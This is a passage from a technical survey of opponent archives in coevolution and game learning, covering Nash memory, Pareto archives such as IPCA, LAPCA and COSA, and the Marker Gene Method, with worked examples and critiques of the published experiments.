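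The argument also assumes that the search will find a winning newcomer whenever one exists. If the search misses one, the memory stops changing and appears to have reached equilibrium. Winning newcomers become harder to find as the mixture improves, and in some games a candidate needs several new traits at once to win. Wang suggests letting candidates evolve against the fixed mixture for some generations before testing them.

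Limiting the reserve weakens the guarantee further. With no reserve, the algorithm discards rock as soon as paper replaces it. When scissors arrives, the pool contains only paper and scissors, so the new mixture is pure scissors. Rock beats scissors, so the algorithm accepts it as a new strategy and replaces scissors with it, and the cycle repeats. A reserve that holds one strategy would prevent this, but in a larger game nobody knows in advance how large the reserve must be.

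Wang also noticed that duplicates can fill a limited memory. Identical strategies split a probability between them and may all survive the next round of discarding, which leaves less room for new strategies. Manning (2010), in *Using Resource-Limited Nash Memory to Improve an Othello Evaluation Function*, still used a limited memory because an unlimited one might be impractical for a game as large as Othello.

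### The intransitive numbers game

Ficici and Pollack tested their memory on a game that Pollack and Richard Watson had designed to produce cycles. Each strategy is a list of whole numbers. The winner is the strategy with the higher number at the position where the two lists are closest. For example, (20, 30) beats (10, 50) on the first number, (60, 35) beats (20, 30) on the second, and (10, 50) beats (60, 35), also on the second. If the numbers go up to 100, the best strategy is (100, 100), which no strategy can beat.

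A dominance tournament that starts with (10, 50) can add (20, 30), but must then reject (60, 35), which loses to (10, 50). Nash memory keeps all three and plays each a third of the time. A new strategy that beats two of them and loses to the third averages +1/3 against this mixture, so Nash memory accepts it, although the dominance tournament would reject it. If the search then finds (70, 60), which beats all three, the mixture shrinks to that one strategy and the others go into the reserve.

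In the 2003 experiments, which ran for up to 500 epochs of 30 generations each, Nash memory outperformed both the dominance tournament and the hall of fame. But it needed a mixture of 123 strategies to get very close to the equilibrium, which is a single strategy, (100, 100).

Kevin Kelly, a student at the University of Central Florida, repeated part of the experiment for a project in *Student Papers Evolutionary Computation Class Spring 2007*, edited by Garibay (2007). Averaged over 20 runs, new candidates' scores against the mixture fell over time, as in the original. But the final mixtures consisted of strategies such as (70, 48) and (69, 72), far from (100, 100). Kelly observes that the falling scores could mean that the memory was getting better or that the search was too weak.

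The search was quite likely weak, given how the numbers were encoded. Each number was the count of ones in a string of 100 bits, and mutation flipped each bit with a probability of 1%. On average, a string with 70 ones lost 0.7 ones and gained 0.3 each time it was copied. Some runs with less mutation and with recombination of parents found no further winner after the 70th or 80th epoch, even though (100, 100) would have beaten their mixtures.

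One of these runs ended with a mixture that played (71, 48) a third of the time and (70, 79) two thirds of the time. This can't be an equilibrium, because one of the two beats the other and so scores above zero against the mixture. Kelly had written the linear program himself and had trouble with rounding errors, so his runs are better evidence of the practical difficulties than of how well a correct Nash memory works.

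Kelly also tried removing every strategy with a probability below 5%, which made the mixture much smaller. In direct matches, the trimmed mixtures did slightly better than the full ones in early epochs and slightly worse in later ones, so rarely used strategies apparently add a little.

### Separate mixtures for attackers and defenders

Attackers can't play against other attackers, so the original Nash memory doesn't fit an attacker-defender game. One workaround is to join each attacker to a defender and treat the pair as a single strategy for a player who takes both roles. But then the algorithm can't raise an attacker's probability without also raising its partner's, even if the partner is a poor defender.

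Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006), in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games*, gave each side its own active set and reserve. The algorithm fills in a cross-play matrix of stored attackers against stored defenders and calculates a separate mixture for each side. In each round, the search proposes an attacker and a defender and tests each against the other side's mixture. If their scores add up to more than zero, the algorithm adds both to the game. The current mixtures' scores against each other always add up to zero, so a positive sum means that at least one new strategy does better than its own side's mixture.

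Take a building with two doors, A and B, of which the defender can guard only one. The attacker gains a point by choosing the unguarded door, and the defender loses that point. If the memory starts with an attack on A and a guard at A, the updates are:

| Current mixtures | Best new attacker | Best new defender | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attack A; guard A | attack B: 1 | guard A: 0 | 1 | attack B joins |
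| attack B; guard A | attack B: 1 | guard B: 0 | 1 | guard B joins |
| A and B equally; A and B equally | either door: ½ | either door: −½ | 0 | stop |

The attacker now gains half a point on average, and neither side can improve by changing only its own strategy. The sum in the fourth column is the total exploitability of the two mixtures, which is how much both sides together could gain by switching to best responses.

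Wang found that the joint test can reject a good newcomer on one side because the newcomer on the other side is poor. Suppose the search in the first row had proposed a guard at B instead of the best response. That defender would score −1 against an attack on A, which would cancel the new attacker's gain of 1, so the algorithm would reject both newcomers. Wang therefore accepts a newcomer if its own score is above zero. In the door game, that threshold would be too strict for defenders, whose equilibrium score is −½, so it would be better to compare each newcomer with its own side's current mixture. The problem doesn't arise with exact best responses, because a best response never scores worse than the current mixture. Wang notes that the original tests, on a small poker game, used best responses.

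### Small networks trained by gradient

A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator that makes fake data with a classifier that is trained to detect it. Oliehoek and Savani's group applied Parallel Nash Memory to GANs in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria*, which replaced an earlier paper, *GANGs* (2017). Ordinary GAN training changes both networks in small steps, so it can get stuck where no small change helps either side, even though a very different network would do better. A mixture can't get stuck this way, because it can always give a better network some probability, however different that network is.

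Each round trains a new generator and a new classifier from random starting weights. To train the generator, the algorithm feeds its output to every classifier in the current mixture, averages their outputs weighted by the mixture's probabilities, and passes the gradient back through all of them. The new classifier trains on real data and on fakes drawn from the stored generators in proportion to their probabilities. After 750 training steps, the algorithm freezes both networks and applies the joint test. If they pass, it plays each against all stored networks on the other side and solves the larger game.

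No stored network changes after that, so new training can't overwrite an old skill. Gradient descent only proposes newcomers, as evolution did in the original version, and the memory works the same way with either method. This is a good reason to expect the stabilising effect to carry over to gradient training, but only for the mixture, not for a single network that keeps learning.

The guarantee still depends on how well the algorithm searches for responses. Oliehoek and colleagues define a resource-bounded equilibrium as a pair of mixtures that neither side can beat with one run of its training procedure. They prove that the algorithm eventually reaches one, because a computer can represent only finitely many networks of a given size. If training always finds a response within ε of the best, neither side can gain more than ε by deviating. But if the training procedure is poor, the algorithm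 may stop at mixtures that a better procedure would easily beat.

The experiments used artificial data with 9 or 16 clusters of points, which makes it easy to see which clusters a generator has missed. Ordinary GANs missed some clusters, while Nash memory covered all of them. With nine randomly placed clusters, Nash memory's mixtures had 1,463 parameters in total, compared with 7,653 for the ordinary GAN. The third method, MGAN, which trains several generators at once, had about 310,000 parameters and still missed one of the nine clusters.

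With Nash memory, the generator placed points in every cluster but did not fill the clusters completely, because a generator's best response is to put all its points where the classifiers are most easily fooled. Lowering the generator's learning rate spread the points out more, but some then fell outside the real data.

To measure exploitability, Oliehoek and colleagues trained a new generator and classifier to attack each finished pair. In one test, these attackers had 453 parameters in total, about three times as many as a pair trained inside Nash memory. In another, the researchers varied the attackers' size. Even the larger attackers gained almost nothing against Nash memory, but small ones could exploit the ordinary GAN. Nash memory also became less exploitable over more rounds, whereas making a GAN or MGAN larger did not reliably help.

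These attackers were new rather than taken from the archive. The result is still only a lower bound, because a stronger attacker might find more weaknesses. Some attacking generators found a weak spot in the Nash memory classifiers, while others got stuck before reaching it. The average may therefore be low partly because the mixture was hard to attack with gradient methods, rather than because it had few weaknesses.

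The comparison with an ordinary GAN also changes more than the archive. The first classifiers trained with Nash memory tended to accept points in narrow beams stretching far from the real data, and generators could always move to another empty region. Oliehoek and colleagues solved this by adding random points from the surrounding area as extra fakes, which made convergence much faster. The networks also differed from the ordinary GAN's in size, learning rate and length of training. Testing a pool of the same small networks, with the same extra fakes but equal probabilities, would show how much the equilibrium calculation contributes. Without that test, it remains possible that the improvement comes largely from using several networks instead of one.

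The method takes a lot of computation because every round trains two networks from scratch and the stored game keeps growing. The result is also a collection of networks, all of which have to be kept. Oliehoek and colleagues suggest discarding old strategies that are no longer useful, but this would bring back the problem of a limited memory. They describe a related method, Fictitious GAN, that trains against past networks without calculating an equilibrium and keeps only the last five. Fictitious GAN produced high-quality images, but its paper did not show that it was harder to exploit than an ordinary GAN. Policy-space response oracles use much the same loop as Parallel Nash Memory to train game-playing agents with reinforcement learning.

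### Learning to imitate a robot

Wang tried Nash memory on Turing Learning, a method for working out the rules behind an agent's behaviour. A population of models imitates the agent, and a population of classifiers tries to tell the models from the agent. The agents were simulated robots that gather in a cluster. Each robot had a sensor that detected whether something was in front of it, and four numbers set the speeds of its two wheels in each case. The models had to find these numbers. The classifiers were small neural networks with 92 weights, but Wang evolved them, so this experiment is not a second test of gradient training.

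Wang did not treat this as a zero-sum game, because the two sides could then disengage, with the classifiers rejecting every model. Nash memory cannot fix this, because it admits only newcomers that already do well. Wang therefore developed a version for non-zero-sum games. This version limited the two memories to about eight and ten strategies, so it lost the guarantee of steady progress.

Over ten runs, this version took 527 seconds on average, compared with 1,486 for plain coevolution, because it played fewer than 4,000 matches per generation instead of 10,000. The models did not learn significantly better. Their estimates of the speeds with an obstacle in view converged slightly faster, but those without an obstacle were less stable, perhaps because candidates were overfitting to the few opponents in the active set. Wang also had to tune by hand how many newcomers to admit. With too few,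 the population hardly changed, and with too many, the best model kept jumping between different solutions.

Wang did not test ten opponents drawn at random, which would have saved about as many matches. The results therefore show that a small set of opponents can be enough, but not that an equilibrium is a good way to choose them.

In the intransitive numbers game, Wang's version converged more easily than plain coevolution, but 100 generations took up to ten minutes instead of less than five seconds. Matches in this game take almost no time. Over 90% of the running time went into calculating equilibria, because the program looked for all of them and a 30-by-30 game could have more than 10,000. In a zero-sum game, one equilibrium is enough, and a linear program finds it much faster. If an attacker's and a defender's scores add up to zero, most of the time is therefore likely to go into training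 the newcomers and playing the matches.

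## Pareto archives: keeping every opponent that tells candidates apart

Pareto methods treat each opponent as a separate test, whereas Nash memory condenses all stored results into one set of probabilities. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. These methods discard only dominated candidates.

Suppose three candidates each play three opponents and win these shares of their games:

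| Candidate | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A has the highest average and C the lowest, but no candidate dominates another, because against opponent 3, B does better than A and C does better than both. A Pareto archive therefore keeps all three. It would reject a fourth candidate that won 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, since C does as well against the first two opponents and better against the third.

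Opponent 3 is the weakest of the three and loses at least 70% of its games, so it would be unlikely to enter a hall of fame. But without it, A would dominate B and C, and the algorithm would discard both. Removing opponent 2 would change nothing, because opponent 1 puts the candidates in the same order. De Jong criticised archives of champions in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (2004) for selecting opponents by how well they play rather than by how much they reveal about candidates.

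### Which candidates and tests stay

An archive could save space by discarding dominated tests as well as dominated candidates. A test is dominated if another is at least as hard for every candidate and harder for at least one. De Jong gives an example in which discarding dominated tests loses a skill. The only stored candidate passes test X and fails test Y. Y is harder for that candidate, so the algorithm discards X. A new candidate then arrives that passes Y but would fail X. It dominates the old candidate on Y, the only remaining test, and replaces it, so no stored candidate can pass X.

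De Jong's Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive (IPCA) never discards a test. It stores candidates and tests separately, so it also works for games with attackers and defenders. Each test has only two outcomes, pass and fail. A round runs as follows:

1. The algorithm removes any stored candidate that another one dominates on the stored tests.
2. A generator, usually an evolutionary algorithm, proposes new candidates and new tests.
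3. Some new candidates look redundant on the stored tests, because a stored candidate dominates them or has identical results. If some of the new tests show that such a candidate is not redundant, the algorithm stores those tests. It also stores a new test that defeats a new candidate which passes all the stored ones.
4. The algorithm checks each new candidate on the enlarged set of tests and stores it unless a stored candidate dominates it or has identical results.

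De Jong's test problem, compare-on-one, is related to the intransitive numbers game. Candidates and tests are lists of numbers. A candidate passes a test if its number is at least as high as the test's in the position where the test's number is highest.

Suppose the archive holds candidate (3, 1) and test (2, 0), which requires at least 2 in the first position. Candidate (1, 3) fails this test, so the algorithm would normally reject it. But if test (0, 2) happens to arrive in the same round, (1, 3) passes it and (3, 1) does not, so the new test and the new candidate both enter the archive. The entry of (1, 3) therefore depends partly on chance. If (3, 3) arrives later, it passes both tests and dominates both older candidates, which leave at the start of the next round. Both tests stay.

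### What IPCA guarantees

De Jong measures progress by the sets of stored tests that a single candidate can pass. Once a stored candidate can pass all the tests in such a set, the archive always contains a candidate that can. Each new candidate that enters the archive can pass a set of tests that no candidate already there could pass in full.

The archive can't get worse because the algorithm removes a candidate only when another passes every stored test that the first one passes, and it never removes a test. Each newcomer adds something because no older candidate passes all the stored tests that the newcomer passes. If one did, it would either have the same results as the newcomer or pass even more tests, and in both cases the algorithm would have rejected the newcomer.

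The proof assumes that tests are pass-or-fail, that repeating a match gives the same result, and that storage for tests is unlimited. If there are finitely many possible candidates and tests, and the generator has some chance of producing each one, the archive eventually reaches the Pareto-optimal set for all possible tests.

Until then, the guarantee covers only tests already in the archive. Suppose it holds tests (1, 0) and (0, 2). Candidate (5, 1) passes only the first, so candidate (1, 2), which passes both, replaces it. If test (4, 0) turns up later, no stored candidate passes it, although the discarded (5, 1) would have. As with Nash memory, results against opponents the search hasn't found can get worse.

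IPCA is less likely to stall than stricter methods with a similar guarantee. Rosin's covering competitive algorithm accepts a new strategy only if it beats all stored opponents. If improving one skill means giving up another, such a strategy may not exist, and the search stops. The dominance tournament can stall for the same reason. IPCA can accept a candidate with a new strength even if it also has weaknesses, but it returns a set of candidates without specifying which one to use, which is a drawback.

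### Progress that doesn't show at first

De Jong tested IPCA on compare-on-one, with three numbers per candidate. Mutation added a random amount between −0.15 and +0.10, so it usually made a number smaller. In a harder version, the algorithm rounded every number down to a multiple of 0.25 before each match. A candidate with 0.25 in one position then needed at least three upward mutations there before its results could improve.

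De Jong compared IPCA with DELPHI, an algorithm that accepts a newcomer only if it dominates an existing individual. He tracked the lowest of a candidate's three numbers, which rises only if all three skills improve, over 10,000 generations and 50 runs. DELPHI was faster without rounding, but with rounding it failed while IPCA continued to improve.

De Jong also ran IPCA's generator without the archive, and candidates got worse instead of better. This directly tests what the archive contributes, which several of the robot experiments did not do. But it doesn't show that the archive helped by keeping informative tests. The generator scored individuals against the current population and its new offspring, not against the archive's tests, though it took parents from the archive 10% of the time. The archive may have helped mainly by reintroducing good candidates that would otherwise have been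 lost to harmful mutations. A hall of fame whose champions could breed would have been a useful comparison.

### Smaller archives

In these experiments, the number of stored candidates stayed small, but the number of tests kept growing. Every new candidate has to be run against all of them, so each round takes more computation than the last. But cutting a Pareto archive to a fixed number of solutions can make its estimate of the Pareto-optimal set oscillate and shrink, as Everson, Fieldsend and Singh (2002) showed in *Full Elite Sets for Multi-objective Optimisation*. They studied ordinary optimisation with several goals, where no opponent is evolving, so a limited archive can oscillate even without an arms race.

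De Jong's version, LAPCA, sorts candidates into layers. The first layer contains the candidates that no other dominates, the second contains those that no other dominates once the first layer is removed, and so on. LAPCA keeps a fixed number of layers, plus enough tests to tell apart candidates in the same layer or in neighbouring ones, and discards the rest.

LAPCA's archive can lose a skill however many layers it has. If each new candidate is better than all earlier ones, the oldest eventually drops out of the last layer. The remaining candidates all pass the test that the oldest one failed, so the test no longer distinguishes between candidates and LAPCA discards it too. Later candidates that fail this test can then replace the ones that pass it. De Jong still found that LAPCA made sustained progress on the rounded version of compare-on-one with small, stable archives.

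*Coevolution Of Neural Networks Using A Layered Pareto Archive* (Monroy, Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2006) tested LAPCA on a more realistic game, Pong. The players were neural networks evolved with NEAT, which lets networks gain structure as they evolve. Players trained with LAPCA did as well as those trained with a hall of fame, and LAPCA's archive took up much less space than the hall of fame.

In 2005 de Jong proposed MaxSolve, which aims for the highest average score instead of a Pareto-optimal set. As Simione and Nolfi describe it, the archive has a maximum size, and newcomers replace the worst-performing candidates if they do better. De Jong found MaxSolve more efficient than IPCA on a test problem over a range of settings, and says it guarantees steady improvement toward the highest average score. But it doesn't protect specialists as IPCA does. If the archive had room for only two of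 the three candidates in the table, it would drop C, and with it the best result against opponent 3.

MaxSolve also removes redundant or dominated opponents to save space. This can distort the average, because a thousand opponents with the same weakness all count towards the average over all possible opponents, but the archive may keep only one. Nolfi and Pagliuca consider removing dominated opponents suitable only for transitive games, so they used a modified version, Maxsolve*, for their robots.

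### Tests that measure the same skill

Jaśkowski and Krawiec's *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution* (2010) reduces the number of tests in a different way. Many tests measure the same skill at different levels of difficulty, like bar heights in the high jump. If every candidate that fails an easier test also fails a harder one, both tests can go on the same scale, and an archive doesn't need to keep every test on that scale.

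Nim with one pile of one stick and another of three has 144 strategies. Merging those that always get the same results leaves six for the first player and nine for the second. The nine second-player strategies serve as tests, and two scales that use only four of these tests in total are enough to preserve every dominance relation among the six first-player strategies.

The Coordinate System Archive (COSA) pools stored and new individuals, removes duplicates and keeps all non-dominated candidates. It then arranges the tests on as few scales as it can. From each scale it looks for one test, as hard as possible, provided that a single candidate passes all the chosen tests. It tries candidates in order of their weakest skill, so that balanced candidates come first. Finally, it adds back any tests and candidates needed to tell others apart. The number of scales is only an estimate, and in the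 Nim example this method would produce three scales instead of two.

Jaśkowski and Krawiec compared COSA with IPCA and with 3-, 5- and 10-layer versions of LAPCA on compare-on-one, with lists of two, three and five numbers. Each run stopped after a million games, and they repeated each setting ten times. The table gives the average number of generations each method completed.

| Numbers per candidate | COSA | IPCA | LAPCA, 3 layers | LAPCA, 5 layers | LAPCA, 10 layers |
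|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 981 | 408 | 915 | 763 | 488 |
| 3 | 928 | 344 | 381 | 133 | 51 |
| 5 | 706 | 345 | 105 | 59 | 41 |

COSA's candidates were the best at every list length. With five numbers, COSA used about 1,400 games per generation, compared with about 24,000 for LAPCA with ten layers. COSA also progressed steadily on the lowest number, while IPCA and LAPCA made no substantial progress on it. COSA had only about twice as many generations as IPCA, so the extra generations probably don't fully explain the difference.

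LAPCA did better than IPCA with two numbers but worse with three. This surprised Jaśkowski and Krawiec because de Jong had found LAPCA better on a similar problem. They suspect the difference arose because they left out crossover, which combines parts of two parents. Crossing (0, 10) with (10, 0) can produce (10, 10), which dominates both parents. Without crossover, specialists accumulate and fill the layers.

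Compare-on-one suits COSA particularly well because it consists of a few separate skills, each with its own scale. COSA also favours candidates whose weakest skill is strong, which is what the lowest number measures. But COSA also came out ahead on a measure of average score, which can rank candidates differently. With two numbers, that measure is half the sum of their squares, so (10, 0) gets 50 and (6, 6) gets 36, although the first candidate's lowest number is 0 and the second's is 6. Jaśkowski and Krawiec leave open how many real problems resemble compare-on-one, and they do not prove that COSA never loses a skill.

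### Turning many results into one score

An archive decides what to keep, but the algorithm that proposes new candidates usually still needs a single score for each. Yo and de Jong compared four ways of calculating it:

- Average score is the share of tests that a candidate passes.
- Weighted score gives more credit for passing tests that few candidates pass.
- Average informativeness combines the average score, which counts for 70%, with a score for making distinctions, which counts for 30%. A test makes a distinction when one candidate passes it and another fails, and a candidate makes one when it passes one test and fails another.
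- Weighted informativeness works the same way but gives more credit for distinctions that few others make.

They used a small problem in which rules update a row of nine cells, each 0 or 1, and should turn every cell to whichever value was more common at the start. Only 512 starting rows are possible, so the researchers could check every rule against all of them. In each generation, coevolution tested 100 rules on 64 rows. A control method tested them on all 512.

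Weighted informativeness produced the best rules. It improved them as fast per generation as the control did, with an eighth of the tests. Its scores also correlated best with the results on all 512 rows. The reported p-values, some as low as 10⁻⁸¹, exaggerate the certainty, because there were only ten runs per method and the statistical tests treat successive generations as independent, although each descends from the last.

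On a parity problem, which asks whether a row of six bits contains an odd number of ones, weighted informativeness was again the best of the four, but testing on every row worked better still. Rewarding tests that tell candidates apart therefore seems to be a good way to choose a small set of tests, though it can't always replace complete testing.

### What neural networks would need

A Pareto archive relies on comparing results test by test, which is difficult when results are noisy. Simione and Nolfi even say that Pareto methods apply only to deterministic problems. Suppose one network is better than another against each of 20 opponents, and each comparison comes out right 90% of the time. The better network will appear better against all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so the archive will usually keep both. With only two opponents, the archive is more likely to make the opposite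 error and discard a network that has a useful skill. If each network is better against one of the two, there is an 18% chance that exactly one comparison comes out wrong, which makes one network seem to dominate the other.

More games reduce the noise, but slowly. For evenly matched players, a win rate measured over 100 games has a standard error of five percentage points. Getting it down to half a point takes 10,000 games for each pair. Ignoring small differences would require fewer games, but a network could then replace one that does slightly better against some opponent. Over many replacements, these small losses could add up to the forgetting that the archive was supposed to prevent.

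Even with perfect measurements, the archive might discard almost nothing. Knowles and Corne (2003) point out that a set of solutions that don't dominate one another can be very large. If snapshots' results against 20 opponents were independent and random, the chance that one snapshot dominated another would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. We would expect only about one case of dominance among 1,000 snapshots. Real snapshots are not this random, since later ones are often better against most opponents. But if a new network can no longer beat even one old opponent that its predecessor could, the predecessor stays in the archive.

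Gradient training also needs a single number to optimize, whereas a Pareto archive gives a separate result for each opponent. Averaging the results recreates the hall of fame, and weighting them by an equilibrium recreates Nash memory. If training instead accepted only changes that help against some opponents and hurt against none, it would stop at the first Pareto-optimal network it reached, because no such change exists there. That network might do well against some opponents and badly against others.

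No published experiment appears to have trained networks by backpropagation or reinforcement learning against a Pareto archive of opponents. Monroy and colleagues evolved their Pong players instead. The robots trained with Maxsolve* did use an estimated gradient, but Maxsolve* aims for a high average score.

*Network-Slice-Aware VNF Orchestration for Mission-Critical IoT in 6G Networks* (2026) describes a related method in which the objectives are goals instead of opponents. It uses PPO to train a neural network to balance three goals. In each training round, the network receives a randomly chosen set of three weights that determine how much each goal matters. Every 50 rounds, the algorithm tests the network on 21 evenly spaced sets of weights and stores snapshots whose results no stored snapshot dominates. The archive typically ends up with 15 to 25 snapshots.

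This solves the problem of the single number, because each set of weights combines three results into one. However, it would be hard to extend to many opponents. Covering all combinations of weights in steps of 0.2 takes 21 sets for three goals, but would take 42,504 for 20 opponents. The archive in this method also only collects snapshots, whereas one that stabilised self-play would have to affect what the network learns next.

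It would be easier to use a Pareto archive to decide which frozen networks to store, as Oliehoek and colleagues did with Nash memory. If the tests were pass-or-fail and repeatable, IPCA's guarantee would hold for the stored collection, though not for a network still in training.

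## The Marker Gene Method: judging against one reference opponent

IPCA and the hall of fame keep adding opponents for as long as a run lasts. The Marker Gene Method, which Hao Shi and colleagues proposed in 2025 and have since revised, relies mainly on one opponent. Candidates on each side play a long-lived member of the opposing population, called the marker, and a sample of that population's current members. The marker stays the same for several generations at a time, which makes scores from different generations easier to compare. The sample is meant to expose candidates that have learned to beat only the marker.

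### How the two scores combine

If *M* is a candidate's score against the marker and *G* is its average score against the sample, its fitness is *αM* + (1 − *α*)*G*, where *α* is the marker's weight. The researcher sets a target score *l*. A candidate that scores below the target against the marker gets the base weight *ω*, for which Shi and colleagues recommend 0.9. Once it reaches the target, the weight becomes

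*α* = *ω* − (*ω* − 0.5)(1 − exp(−*skβ*))

Here *β* is how far the candidate exceeds the target against the marker, *k* is how far it falls short of the target against the sample (zero if it doesn't), and *s* sets how sharply the weight responds.

For example, a candidate might score 0.95 against the marker and 0.85 against the sample, with a target of 0.9, a base weight of 0.9 and a sharpness of 100. Both *β* and *k* are 0.05, so *skβ* is 0.25 and exp(−0.25) is about 0.78. The marker's weight drops from 0.9 to about 0.81, and the candidate's fitness is about 0.93. The table compares it with three others under the same settings.

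| Score against marker | Score against sample | Marker's weight | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The second candidate has the same two scores as the first, but swapped, and ends up well behind it. Beating the marker takes priority, and the marker's weight never falls below one half.

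The last two rows show an odd side effect of the penalty for overfitting to the marker. The third and fourth candidates do equally well against the sample, and the third does better against the marker. But the third gets the lower fitness, because the penalty starts only when a candidate reaches the target, and the fourth falls just short. A Pareto archive would discard the fourth candidate because the third dominates it.

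In rock-paper-scissors, the changing weight can reverse a ranking. Suppose the marker plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, while the current opponents play rock 20%, paper 30% and scissors 50%. Pure paper scores +0.1 against the marker and −0.3 against the sample. If the marker's weight were fixed at 0.9, pure paper's fitness would be +0.06, above the zero that an equal mixture of the three moves always gets. With a target of −0.005 and a sharpness of 100, the formula lowers the marker's weight to 0.52, which reduces pure paper's fitness to −0.09, below that of the equal mixture.

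### When the marker changes

In the original version, the algorithm replaces the marker only when two counts are high enough. The buffer count is the number of generations in a row in which the 75th-percentile candidate in the population that plays against the marker has had a fitness above the target. The persistence count is the number of generations in a row that a possible successor from the marker's own population has survived with a fitness above the target.

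Both counts must reach 1 divided by the share of the population the algorithm removes each generation. If it removes 20%, both must reach five, because five generations are enough to replace everyone. Among the qualifying individuals, the one with the longest record becomes the marker, and fitness only breaks ties. If none qualifies, the old marker stays.

Replacing the marker too soon defeats its purpose, because if a few lucky games can trigger a change before the population has learned to beat it, the reference opponent will shift almost as often as the ordinary ones. But if a marker stays too long, candidates learn to exploit its particular weaknesses. The marker that plays 40% rock loses an average of 0.1 points per game to pure paper and breaks even against an equal mixture, so the longer it stays, the more it pushes the population towards paper.

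### What the stability analysis proves

The proofs cover strictly competitive games, in which any change of strategies that helps one player hurts the other. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) proved that every such game is a zero-sum game with each player's payoffs possibly multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The proofs therefore cover little beyond zero-sum games.

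Shi and colleagues first analyse a fixed marker. In this case, the population evolves much as it would against an unchanging opponent, except that the sample sometimes changes the order in which candidates rank. The probability of such a reversal is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games. They then show that a new marker is very unlikely to be worse in general than the one it replaces if the population is large and the required counts are high.

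The last part concerns behaviour near an equilibrium. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) gives an intuitive explanation of why learners in zero-sum games tend to cycle. Each point in a small cloud of possible starting points moves according to the learning rule. If the cloud's volume stays constant, the learners neither converge nor diverge, and they end up cycling. Shi and colleagues prove that their method makes the cloud shrink near an equilibrium. They conclude that a population there returns after small disturbances, and that weak random noise takes exponentially long to drive it away.

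A shrinking cloud does not always guarantee this. If a cloud becomes twice as long and a quarter as wide, its area halves, but the points at its ends move further apart. When the learning rule moves points round an equilibrium in a plane, as it does for one population playing rock-paper-scissors, a shrinking cloud does mean that the points spiral inwards. With two populations, or with more than three moves, a proof also has to show that the cloud contracts in every direction.

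### Rock-paper-scissors and robust designs

The main test of the original version used two populations of 100 rock-paper-scissors players. Each player was a set of three probabilities. The algorithm removed the worst 20% of each population every generation. The target was −0.005. Shi and colleagues compared the method with plain coevolution, coevolution with a hall of fame, and coevolution with a Pareto rule for updating the population.

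The experiments measured how far each population's average strategy was from the equilibrium using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero at the equilibrium, about 0.01 for a population that plays 40% rock and 30% of each other move, and about 1.1 for one that always plays rock. Plain coevolution and the hall of fame kept cycling. The Pareto rule stagnated because its population lost diversity. Only the marker method settled near the equilibrium, and it came closer with populations of 100 than of 50.

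The comparison puts the hall of fame at a disadvantage because it considers only the current population. The average strategy of the stored champions might still have approached the equilibrium, as the archive's did in the earlier worked example. Shi and colleagues would need to measure that average to find out.

The marker method also benefited from its target score of −0.005, which is just below the equilibrium score of zero. In most real problems, nobody knows the equilibrium score in advance.

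A second test had no known equilibrium. One population consisted of designs, each a list of ten numbers scored on two conflicting goals, and the other of small disturbances that made the designs worse. Shi and colleagues added the marker to an existing coevolutionary algorithm for this problem and ran both versions ten times. The designs improved overall. In cross-tests, the disturbances found with the marker did about 38% more damage than those found without it. But the designs held up about 5% less well in the worst case, so the marker helped the disturbances more clearly than the designs.

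### A memory for Shapley's game

Once the original algorithm replaces a marker, it no longer tests candidates against the old one, so the population can lose the ability to beat it. Shi and colleagues therefore added a memory pool, an archive of former markers together with their strongest opponents at the time. Before each generation, the algorithm tests these pairs against the current population and returns those that still do well to the candidates that breed. If progress stops, it also brings back the oldest strategy from a second store of discarded ones.

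The Marker Gene Method was tested on a game based on one that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. It works like rock-paper-scissors, except that the winner gets one point and a player who loses or draws gets nothing. The payoffs don't add up to a constant, so the stability proofs don't apply. The only equilibrium is still to play all three moves equally often. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) explains that Shapley used his game to prove that fictitious play, which trains against the whole history of past play, doesn't always reach an equilibrium. Fictitious play settles down in ordinary rock-paper-scissors but cycles through six outcomes here.

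Plain coevolution failed in this game. The marker alone brought the populations closer to the equilibrium, but only the version with the memory pool settled there reliably. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the memory pool only made convergence faster and more precise. Comparing the marker with and without the memory pool is useful because only the memory changes. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of returning old strategies to the population from the effect of reviving discarded ones, and the target of 0.3 again came from the known equilibrium score of one third.

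The equilibrium is also not clearly the better outcome. The cycle consists of the six outcomes in which one player wins, so two players who follow it share one point per game and average half a point each. At the equilibrium, a third of games are draws and each player averages only a third of a point. Settling down is therefore a success if the goal is to reach a Nash equilibrium, but not if it is to get the highest average score.

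### The revised version against stronger rivals

In the revision, Shi and colleagues combined the marker with an evolution strategy like the one that trained Nolfi and Pagliuca's robots. This kind of strategy produces an entirely new set of candidates each generation, so no individual can build a long record of survival.

The algorithm instead archives the candidate above the target that does best against the sample. When the archive is full, the algorithm drops the oldest entry. Once the best candidate's fitness has exceeded the target for a set number of generations in a row, the algorithm picks a new marker at random from the archive. A strategy that the learner has abandoned can therefore become the marker again. Another addition adjusts the target automatically, so researchers no longer have to set it by hand.

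The original paper described the marker method as clearly better than the three evolutionary methods it was tested against. The revision tests it against stronger methods, and the results are more mixed. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, optimistic gradient descent, which uses the previous gradient to correct each step, ends closer to the equilibrium than the marker method does. In a version with 1,000 moves, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the relative of Parallel Nash Memory mentioned earlier, comes closest. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't win on every measure, but argue that it does well across all the games, whereas optimistic gradient descent and fictitious play do well in small versions of rock-paper-scissors but less consistently elsewhere.

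Running times differ widely too. The table gives the approximate number of seconds per run.

| Method | 3 moves | 100 moves | 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
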